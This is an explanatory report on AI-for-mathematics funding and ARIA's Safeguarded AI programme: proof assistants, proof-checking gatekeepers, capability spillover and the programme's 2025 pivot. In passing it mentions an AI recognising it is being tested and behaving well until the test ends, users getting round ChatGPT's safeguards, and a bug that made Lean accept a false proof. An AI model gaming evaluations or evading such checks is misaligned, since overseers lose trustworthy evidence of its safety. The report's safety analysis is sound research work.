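# Why AI safety funders back or avoid AI for mathematics

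## What is being funded, and why might it matter for AI safety?

AI for mathematics is the effort to build AI systems that find proofs and turn ordinary mathematical writing into code a machine can check. Since 2024, a British research agency, the research arm of the US Department of Defense and a philanthropic fund backed by a trading firm have funded it. The British agency wants proofs that make AI safer to use, while the other two mainly want to speed up mathematical research. Grantmakers that exist to reduce the dangers of AI have mostly funded other work, and some worry that building better proof-finding systems could also help make AI more capable in general.

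### Proof assistants, provers and autoformalization

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of mathematics written as code. The most important one here is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Its shared library has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to Lean (2026), a talk from the project's developers. Many of these contributors have never met, but as de Moura points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), they can work together because the machine does the checking they would otherwise have to do for each other.

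Writing a single page of mathematics this way takes anywhere from a day to several weeks of expert work, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. Two kinds of AI system could take over this work. Autoformalization systems translate ordinary text into the language of a proof assistant. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) gives Lean and Rocq as examples of proof assistants. Provers search for proofs, usually ones a proof assistant can check. Some systems do both.

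Take the sentence "the square of an odd number is odd". One Lean version is:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by ring⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The next line states the theorem that, given a number n and evidence h that n is odd, n × n is odd too. Everything after the word `by` is the proof. It extracts k from the evidence, replaces n with 2k + 1, and uses 2k² + 2k as the number that makes the square odd, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Autoformalization would produce the definition and the theorem, and a prover would produce the proof.

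Lean then expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that only checks such steps. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in the tools that find or expand proofs cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever those tools produce.

### What a checked proof does not guarantee

If "2 *" is deleted from the first line, "Odd" means n = k + 1 for some k, which is true of every number except zero. The theorem's name and wording stay the same. A prover would quickly find a new proof, since the square of a positive number is positive, and Lean would correctly accept it. Only a person who reads the definition will notice that the theorem is no longer about odd numbers.

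Mistakes like this are harder to spot in real mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum (roughly, an unbroken curve over a closed, bounded stretch has a highest point). If the translator forgets to require that the set is non-empty, the statement becomes false, so a prover will fail and somebody may investigate. If the translator instead swaps the order of two phrases, "some point is at least as high as every point" becomes "for every point, some point is at least as high". That is trivially true, since each point is as high as itself, so a prover will succeed. The paper argues that errors which leave a statement provable are the most likely to survive, and that a trivial fact can then be stored in a library and mistaken for a deep one.

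The source text can also be wrong or incomplete. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks to test translation into Lean, and flagged 18 that were false as printed or had lost their context during extraction.

In a milder case from November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the forum thread opened by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct but added that Erdős had posed two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Lean could not check whether this was the version mathematicians cared about.

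The checking software can also have bugs. In September 2026 a security firm got Lean to show tick marks next to a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic had already announced a genuine Lean proof of 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that one text-handling function gave an empty string under its logical definition but a non-empty one when it ran as compiled code. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. The bogus proof used an option that requires users to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof also relied on the compiler. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells users to inspect that list, where only three standard axioms should appear.

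This second weakness is easier to manage. Lean's maintainers fixed the fault within five days, and several independently written kernels exist to catch one another's errors. But extra kernels would not reveal that a definition of "odd" is wrong. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", the Lean manual therefore recommends that a human write the theorem statement in a trusted environment and that a separate tool confirm that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

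### How the tools could serve safety

The same method works on software. Formal verification means proving that a program, device or controller meets a precisely stated requirement, called its specification. The Lean developers report that a general-purpose AI, working alone, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Microsoft is verifying its core cryptographic library with Lean, and Amazon's cloud business already runs verified code that protects personal data used in statistics.

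Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the British programme she directs, cites a US military project in which components verified with proofs of this kind withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of the components was an operating-system core called seL4. The obstacle was that the effort of proving scaled badly with the size of the system. AI provers could remove that obstacle, at a time when AI is also making attacks easier.

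AI for mathematics also has a more direct use in AI safety. Some claims are hard to establish but easy to check once somebody supplies the right evidence, called a proof certificate. Ammann's example is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as a system runs and so shows that the system will settle down. Finding one for a power grid controlled by a neural network may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, and the program that checks it can be small. An AI could therefore do the search without anyone having to trust it.

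In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues extended the idea to the AI system itself. Their scheme needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification within the model. The trouble with the word "odd" is much worse here, because nobody has a one-line definition of "acceptable". Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

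Sceptics doubt that formality helps safety as much as it appears to. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that formal code can be sloppy too. It describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major problem because Lean showed only a few red underlines in his proof. Those underlines marked errors, so he did not have a valid proof.

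### How they could work against it

Capability spillover is any gain in general AI ability that results from work funded to improve AI safety. In debates about these grants, the term covers three worries that need different remedies.

**Misuse of the funded tool.** A system that can prove a program free of a certain flaw can also help someone look for the flaw. Mathematics also has dangerous applications. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) lists faster factoring of semiprimes (products of two primes) among the hard problems that the US defence programme hopes to speed up. Much of today's encryption is secure only because factoring semiprimes is slow.

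**AI for mathematics could speed up progress in general AI ability.** A proof assistant checks proofs automatically, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts without a human grader. The fear is that the resulting skill carries over from proofs to programming, planning and AI research. Tom Kalil, whose organisation runs the AI for Math Fund, counts that carry-over as a benefit. In Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, he says he hopes the work will "improve the reasoning capabilities of AI models", lead to new theorems and make software more secure.

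Grants could draw talented people into capabilities work, because the people they train may later change jobs. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* offered students $20,000 to $30,000 to spend ten weeks with its funded teams in summer 2026. Speakers from five AI companies presented their technology for the launch of the US defence programme, according to DARPA's *expMath*. These examples show how people could leave academic or safety research for a company, but they don't show that anyone has.

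Keeping a tool secret would limit its misuse but do little to affect where its builders work next. In practice, the funders lean towards openness. For example, the AI for Math Fund requires open release of all code and data, which makes them available to AI companies too.

How much this funding matters depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a grant produces a prover in January, and a company would have released an equally good one in June. The grant's harms and benefits are then limited to those of having the prover five months earlier. Funders already reason this way about benefits. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) wants projects that are "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario", and ARIA, the British agency, looks for capabilities that would probably not arrive without it. A safety-minded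 funder also has to ask whether the harms would have happened anyway.

The other recurring idea in these arguments is differential progress, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Ammann argues for her programme on these grounds, saying that AI agents produce software far faster than anyone can verify it, so money spent on verification narrows the gap between the two. If the same money sped up the AI agents just as much, the gap would not narrow.

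### Who pays

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) presented mathematical safeguards as a way to reduce the risks of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). The programme changed course in 2026, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still describes the programme's purpose as the safe deployment of AI.

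The AI for Math Fund began with a gift from the trading firm XTX Markets. Bloomberg's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Pours Millions Into AI for Mathematicians* (2024) put the gift at $9.2 million, and the fund has since more than tripled. Its stated purpose is mathematical discovery, and the software security that Kalil mentions is a side benefit.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath). In its solicitation, DARPA justifies the programme on the grounds of American technological leadership. The solicitation mentions "safer" AI algorithms in one item of a list that also covers climate models and quantum computing, which is too little to count as a safety motive. It gives no total budget. UCLA's contract is worth $5 million and NYU counts 13 teams in the first cohort, so the total might be about $65 million if the other contracts are similar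 in size, but they may well not be.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of the safety grantmakers. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* cited the risk of misaligned AI, systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, as the reason for funding research. AI provers are not among the 21 priority areas it listed, though it allowed proposals for work outside them. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who use their own judgement to choose projects.

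| Funder | Kind of body | Start | Sum | Stated aim | AI safety a named motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | UK public research agency | Mid-2024, to end of 2027 | £59m | Use AI agents to model and verify critical systems | Yes |
| Renaissance Philanthropy, AI for Math Fund | Philanthropic fund | December 2024 | $31.5m after the 2026 increase | Speed up mathematical discovery | No |
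| DARPA, expMath | US defence research agency | Call in April 2025; 36 months, budgeted from January 2026 | No total in the call | Build an AI co-author for pure mathematics | No |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic grantmaker | 2025 call | About $40m planned | Understand and control misaligned AI | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Pooled donor fund | 2017 | Varies with donations | Reduce catastrophic risks, especially from AI | Yes |
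| Manifund regrantors | Individuals with grant budgets | 2023 | Varies by regrantor | Make fast grants, many of them for AI safety | Yes, for many |

If expMath makes AI better at reasoning in general, that spillover is an added benefit for DARPA. The same spillover from a grant by ARIA or Coefficient Giving could defeat the grant's purpose.

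## How did ARIA expect mathematical proof to reduce the risk from AI?

ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. He wanted people to let a powerful AI control something important only after a machine had checked a proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit. AI provers were central to this plan because they would have to find most of the proofs.

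### What testing cannot rule out

Developers mostly check AI models by trying them out. In an evaluation, they ask the model a fixed set of questions, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled people try to make the model behave as badly as possible, and the developer releases it if they fail. Dalrymple objected in ARIA's 2024 thesis that both methods cover a finite number of cases. They can prove that a model has a problem, but passing them is weak evidence about prompts that nobody tried. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back into it, which multiplies the situations testers would have to cover.

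Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made the same case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They pointed out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also considered a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate under those conditions is probably below one per million miles, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A capable AI could also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

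Dalrymple wanted a proof that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability that the system goes on to do something unsafe is at most p. A proof can cover all of these conditions, just as the proof about odd numbers covers every odd number, whereas testers can only try finitely many.

### How the gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple called the safeguard a gatekeeper. It lets an AI act only when a checked proof shows that the risk stays below the agreed bound. He suggested balancing an electricity grid as one of its first uses. An AI controller would continually decide how much power each station and battery supplies, so that supply matches demand and the grid's frequency stays steady.

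The work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves. AI systems would draft it from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and human experts would review every change, much as programmers review code. The model assigns probabilities to uncertainties that have usable statistics, such as errors in the wind forecast. For uncertainties that don't, such as what an attacker might do, it lists a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

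Next comes the specification. The example in the thesis compares two versions of the future, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing:

```
P( someone comes to harm if the AI acts,
   and would not have done if it did nothing ) < 1/10,000
```

A blackout that would have happened anyway does not count against the controller. But a controller that never did anything would pass this test, so the plan also called for specifying what counts as doing the job well. Groups with a stake in the system would decide how much risk was acceptable.

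An AI then searches for a proof certificate, such as the barrier certificate, one of the types ARIA listed. For example, suppose a fault in a simplified power grid has moved the frequency one notch away from normal, and a blackout occurs at five notches. At each step, the controller brings the frequency one notch back with a probability of at least 10/11. Otherwise, the frequency moves one notch further away. The episode ends when the frequency returns to normal or a blackout occurs.

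The AI proposes a danger score for each position:

| Notches from normal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (blackout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The checker only has to confirm that, on average, the score never rises from one step to the next. At two notches, for instance, the average after the next step is at most 10/11 × 0.0001 + 1/11 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is the grid's current score. The average doesn't rise at one, three or four notches either. The episode starts with a score of 0.0001, so the average can never exceed that. Since a blackout scores 1, its probability is at most 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The checker calculates four small sums and runs no simulations, and it doesn't matter how the AI came up with the scores.

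A real grid has a huge number of continuously changing quantities, and its controller would be a neural network, so a suitable score is far harder to find. Dalrymple therefore planned to train the controller with verification in mind. When a proof failed, the cases that broke it would go back into training, and developers could also shrink the network to make it easier to analyse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* estimates that the checker would need only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

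The safeguards would continue after the controller went live. Operators cannot simply switch off a grid controller that misbehaves, so one design in the thesis keeps a simpler backup controller ready. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state after it. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, since the check on the previous action has already shown that it can bring the grid to a safe state. Other software monitors for data that does not fit the world model.

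Later in 2024 Dalrymple relaxed what would count as a guarantee. ARIA's revised thesis also accepted methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever, as long as they searched for the worst cases. This made the research more likely to succeed. But such a method may give no bound on the remaining risk if it stops after a week, and Dalrymple had found the same problem with ordinary testing.

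### Three claims the programme set out to refute

Many researchers thought guarantees like these were impossible or not worth the effort. Dalrymple divided their doubts into three claims and made refuting each one the goal of a separate technical area (TA) of the programme. The TA numbers below are the original ones, which ARIA changed in 2026.

| Sceptical claim | Technical area | Evidence that would refute it |
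|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | TA1, tooling | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems |
| Even with a specification, an AI that provably meets it could not compete | TA2, machine learning | A simulated controller with proven risk bounds that performs better, and copes better with shocks, than uncertified ones |
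| Even if such an AI existed, the economy would use ordinary AI instead | TA3, applications | An organisation that uses one in its real operations |

ARIA expected to learn something valuable from success in any one of the three areas, and thought that success in all three would show a workable path to safe and very powerful AI.

Dalrymple looked for applications where scientists already understood the system, small differences in starting conditions did not greatly change the outcome, and there was an existing method to beat. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they favour systems that are easy to model. Certifying a grid controller would therefore be little evidence that anyone could certify a chatbot that advises millions of people.

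### Why rival developers might agree to wait

A safe grid controller does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. Dalrymple hoped that AI behind gatekeepers would eventually help defend society against such systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of securing water, power and communications against cyberattacks. Once the defences were good enough, developers could safely drop the restrictions. Until then, they would all have to keep them, and each would give up income by doing so.

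In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to consider whether they would agree to this. He imagined two rival developers. Each can play safe, by using superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the defences are ready, or race ahead with mainstream AI. Which game they are in depends on two numbers: T, the years of research and development needed, and α₀, the share of unrestricted AI's value that a safe developer can still earn during those years.

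Counting over all future years, a safe developer keeps this share of the value:

```
α = α₀ × (1 − γ^T) + γ^T,   where γ = 1/1.0533
```

Here γ discounts future income by 5.33% a year, which was the US central bank's interest rate at the time. A 13-year wait would account for about 49% of all discounted value. A developer that earns 6% of the normal amount during the wait and the full amount afterwards therefore keeps about 54% of the total value.

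The remaining assumptions are that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident that leaves everyone with nothing, compared with 0.6% for safe AI, and that a safe developer has only a 5% chance of beating a racing rival. The loser is also assumed to keep 10% of the value if a mainstream developer wins without an accident, but at least 99% if a safe developer wins, because a safe winner would share the gains.

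The table shows a developer's expected payoff under these assumptions, where 1 is the value of winning with unrestricted AI and having no accident. The last row matches Dalrymple's published payoffs, and the others follow from his formulas. The 20-year row was added as an example of a prisoner's dilemma, because none of his points was one.

| Wait and share of value kept meanwhile | Both play safe | I race, rival plays safe | Both race | I play safe, rival races | Game |
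|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Deadlock |
| 20 years, 5% | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.07 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 | Stag hunt |
| 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, both developers prefer racing over joint restraint (0.28 against 0.23), so they would refuse even a perfectly enforceable treaty.

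In a prisoner's dilemma, two developers each do better if both play safe (0.38) than if both race (0.28). But either does better still by racing while the other plays safe (0.49), so an agreement to play safe will collapse unless somebody enforces it.

If its rival plays safe, a developer now does best by playing safe too (0.53 against 0.50), so joint restraint has become a Nash equilibrium, where neither developer gains by changing course alone. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. This game is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own.

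Dalrymple believed that people saw the world as in the top row, with 30 years of work ahead and 3% of the value in the meantime. He hoped a successful programme would move that perception to 13 years and 6%. He expected the reality to be better still, at 10 years and about 20%, although his detailed calculation used 16.9%. These figures were his own judgements, and they explain why he thought a modest public programme could matter so much. The £59 million would only have to fund enough evidence to change what developers believed about the two numbers, not the whole defence of society. A developer that believes it is in a deadlock has little reason to pay for that evidence itself.

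ARIA's thesis summarised the target as a wait of under 15 years, with developers earning more than 5% of the value in the meantime. The actual boundary is a curve, because a larger share can make up for a longer wait. With a 5% share, the game stops being a stag hunt when the wait reaches about 14 years. For it to remain a stag hunt, a 15-year wait requires a share of about 9%, and a 20-year wait about 23%. If the wait is 13 years or less, playing safe can be a developer's best reply even if it earns nothing in the meantime.

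The strength of this argument depends on how much developers trust each other and how much they fear accidents. At 13 years and 6%, playing safe is the better bet only if a developer is at least 87% sure its rival will do the same. At 10 years and 16.9%, it needs to be only 57% sure. Dalrymple also put the chance of a mainstream accident at 50%, the estimate he was least confident in. If developers put that chance below about 47%, the 13-year case becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. For the 10-year case, the threshold is about 34%. A working grid controller would therefore not be enough to make developers hold back. They would also have to believe that racing was very dangerous, which a grid controller does not show. By 2026, ARIA itself thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

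### Does a proof about a model cover the real world?

This assumes that the guarantees are achievable, which critics disputed from the start. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has such a proof for the physical behaviour of any machine in use today. In his example, the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about parachutes, weather or faulty transistors. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

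Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe pointed out in an online reply that the approach does not need one, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm, such as ARIA's one in 10,000. Dickson's argument about models is harder to answer, because that figure also describes the model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who later took over ARIA's programme, addressed this problem in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real figure is 20 or 49, and a proof that works for every temperature below 50 will hold in both cases. Engineers can therefore allow for what they don't know by using wide margins. But wider margins make the proof harder to find, and if they are wide enough, no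 useful controller can be proved safe.

Some chance remains that reality falls outside the margins, and Dalrymple and his co-authors offered a formula for it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then something proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A grid controller that acts every four seconds takes 21,600 steps a day. With ε at one in a million, the formula guarantees only about 98% for a single day, however good the proof is. To keep the daily risk from model error at one in 10,000, ε would have to be about one in 200 million. Confirming a figure that small would probably require the kind of long testing that proofs were supposed to replace.

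Dalrymple and his co-authors had two broader replies. The first was that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. The second was that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a world model at least lets others challenge them.

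The second reply is stronger, because a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. A dangerous AI's internal predictions might also be in a form that no human could audit, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

### Who can define harm?

Even a perfect model of the world is no use without a specification of what to avoid. Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a chosen normal level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Somebody still has to choose the normal level and put a value on every outcome. The paper presents the definition as a starting point that would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

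A simpler substitute may not help, because an AI told to avoid something that usually accompanies harm may find other ways to cause harm. The more capable the AI, the more precise the specification has to be. The paper responds that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI systems can help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree.

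Biology shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Dickson questioned the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. He noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, replied to this kind of criticism in a comment on Ammann's essay. He said he had never proposed that a computer should work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would stop a DNA-making machine from producing any others.

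That version looks achievable, because comparing a sequence with a list doesn't require a theory of disease. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, also contains the ambitious version. Dickson's criticism applies to one of its examples, an AI that uses a model of how molecular structures cause disease to verify whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set bound.

People are even harder to model. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The framework deals with unpredictable humans by listing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. That can work for a car, which only has to avoid hitting people wherever they might step. For a chatbot, the range would have to include everything a person might do after reading an answer, and almost no answer is safe in all of those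 cases.

### Was the plan too speculative?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overclaim. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that even a small modern AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. Omohundro agreed that direct proofs about such models were unlikely to be practical. He preferred to leave the model unverified and have a gatekeeper check each action it proposes and an accompanying proof that the action is safe. This avoids the problem of the network's size, but the gatekeeper still needs a world model and a specification.

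Hatfield-Dodds's other objection concerned competition. Some supporters hoped the world could manage with AI tools that answer questions and never act for themselves. He replied that anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. A gatekeeper has the same weakness, because it restrains only the people who choose to use one. Dalrymple used game theory to try to show why people might make that choice.

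In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, which was a fair request. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was already paying for projects to test the idea. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that the approach contradicted itself, since anyone who really had a guarantee would not need to monitor the system afterwards. This objection is weak, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and monitoring checks whether it still is. Ammann claimed only that the approach deserved serious investment alongside others, and acknowledged that it might fail.

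### Could anyone build the provers safely?

The plan also depended on much better AI provers, which raises the worry about capability spillover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a way to build one. An AI translates the existing literature of mathematics and computer science into formal statements, and a prover tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if it can be proved and is as useful for proving other results as the original was. Both systems then train on the successes. The usefulness test would help catch mistranslations like the faulty definition of "odd".

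Dalrymple and his co-authors argued that this training would be fairly safe. The AI would interact only with a proof checker and read only mathematics and computer science. It would know little about the outside world and have no way to affect it, which would limit its ability to seek power.

This is a reasonable argument about the prover itself, but it does not address what other developers might do with the method. The method came from a 2020 paper by Christian Szegedy, one of the co-authors, and the paper's title called it a promising path towards "autoformalization and general artificial intelligence". ARIA's programme could not rely on the argument either, because Dalrymple planned to start from frontier models, which had already learned a great deal about the world. He wanted strict secrecy for that part of the work.

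## How did ARIA try to contain the capabilities it paid for, and why did it change course?

ARIA warned in the 2024 thesis that if the machine-learning part of Dalrymple's programme succeeded, it "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as making accidents less likely. ARIA therefore planned to publish the tools for writing and checking proofs, but keep secret the AI systems that would find the proofs. In late 2025 it cancelled the AI systems before anyone had built them, and began to hope that AI companies would train their models on the published tools.

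### Why a safeguard could help a wrongdoer

The machine-learning area, originally numbered TA2, was supposed to produce a general method for training an AI that provably meets a given specification. Such a method could work for harmful specifications too. If it can certify that a controller holds a power grid's frequency steady, it could, with a different specification, certify one that pushes the frequency out of bounds. Unreliable AI also hinders people who want to cause harm, and a guarantee would remove that obstacle.

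ARIA described part of the problem more mildly, as a risk that the specifications would not reflect the views of everyone affected. It planned to pay social scientists, under a sub-area called TA1.4, to work out how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks and decide whether to release a new system. That might help an honest operator who had overlooked somebody, but it would not stop a thief with a copy of the software, so the thesis added that the results must not, at least at first, "proliferate irreversibly". Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that training produces, are on other people's computers.

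### Open tools and closed models

The thesis set different rules for each area:

| Area (original number) | What it would produce | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling (TA1) | Languages for world models and specifications, a proof checker, an interface for experts | Anyone, under permissive open-source licences |
| Machine learning (TA2) | AI that drafts world models, searches for proofs and trains controllers | Only those the host organisation approved |
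| Applications (TA3) | Products for particular industries | Whoever the teams that built them chose to supply |

Open tooling would spread faster, and Dalrymple also hoped that rival developers would one day use it to check each other. A developer could hand over a certificate showing that its AI kept to internationally agreed rules, and a rival could verify the certificate with the same public checker. A patchwork of patents would complicate this, so ARIA barred the tooling teams from patenting their work unless they promised not to use the patents aggressively.

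The machine-learning team would work under strict non-disclosure agreements and rules about staff devices. It would mostly rely on trade secrets rather than patents, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly. The secrecy would cover the weights and most concrete ideas for algorithms. Ideas are much harder to contain, since a researcher can leave with one in memory without copying a file. ARIA allowed for some sharing with partner organisations abroad, particularly of information needed to make their systems safe together.

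The division was never complete, because anyone with a capable model and enough computing power could have used feedback from the open toolkit to train a prover. The toolkit would include an interface through which a training program could submit a neural network and proofs about it. If a proof failed, the toolkit would return a counterexample or an explanation of the error.

### One award of £18 million

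In April 2025 ARIA invited proposals to host all the machine-learning work in one organisation. The award was £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, for two years of work ending in December 2027. ARIA first set aside £1 million to fund three and a half months of planning by up to five small teams, then opened the main competition to everyone.

ARIA envisaged a secure production facility for frontier AI. The most advanced system inside would be too dangerous to deploy directly, but people could use it to make narrower products, each with mathematical guarantees for its specific task.

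The host had to be a non-profit based in the UK. For-profit companies could not apply, nor could universities that wanted to host the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. A diverse board whose sole mission was to serve humanity would oversee decisions about releasing algorithms, models, code and products. ARIA pointed applicants to a report by the think tank RAND on protecting model weights from theft. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders, equal to a fifth of ARIA's contribution. ARIA could reject every team if none inspired enough confidence.

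Most of the application was about governance, with up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation and up to ten for the technical plan. Applicants had to explain, for example, how they would stop a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence from separating the inventions from the original mission. They also had to show how they would obtain enough money and computing power without weakening the board. The social scientists in TA1.4 would look for faults in how the organisation decided what to release.

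These precautions were serious, but they did not cover an AI company's own research. A company could set up a non-profit to receive the award, then finance it, share its brand with it and sign licensing agreements with it, as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. ARIA had a practical reason to allow this, because it wanted to start from frontier models and AI companies build most of those. But the facility could contain only what its own staff added to such a model. If the company that supplied the model made the same advance in its own laboratory, the board would have no control over the release.

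In one of the technical questions, ARIA required applicants to forecast how much their own work would improve their results over two years, while allowing for general progress in AI. Within months, ARIA decided that general progress would deliver much of what it had planned to buy.

### Why ARIA cancelled the award

Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same trend over the last four or five models.

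Around the 1 October application deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select none of the teams. "What if we just stop it right now?" the technology officer asked. Dalrymple had not realised this was an option and quickly agreed, as did the chief executive when they called him.

Dalrymple said that a dedicated team had become much less valuable because many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive "by default". He did not blame the applicants, although ARIA had wondered in 2024 whether it could attract strong enough people to Britain for this work.

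His evidence was stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. The METR results he cited measured the length of the software tasks that AI could complete. In 2026 ARIA also cited a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models wrote programs and proved them correct for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. So general-purpose models were already learning to do the proof search that ARIA had planned to fund. Neither result shows that they would learn to train a certified controller for a power grid, which was another of the award's four objectives.

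ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. That was more than the £14.2 million total budget of its earlier call for software teams to build the toolkit and its interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a funding notice. The toolkit had been for certifying the control of physical systems such as power grids, but Dalrymple now wanted it to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together as well.

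ARIA changed the applications area next. The original aim was to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI, as a product behind a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chatbot. This would have mattered most if developers were still willing to keep their riskiest models from the public. In 2026 ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", where "dual-use" means useful for both good and harm. ARIA dropped its planned second call for physical applications and let the existing projects finish.

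### From secrecy to training material

In the same interview, Dalrymple said that ARIA would publish the toolkit so that frontier AI companies could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. He said the companies were eager for difficult new training tasks, and that examples such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol could be "invaluable" to them.

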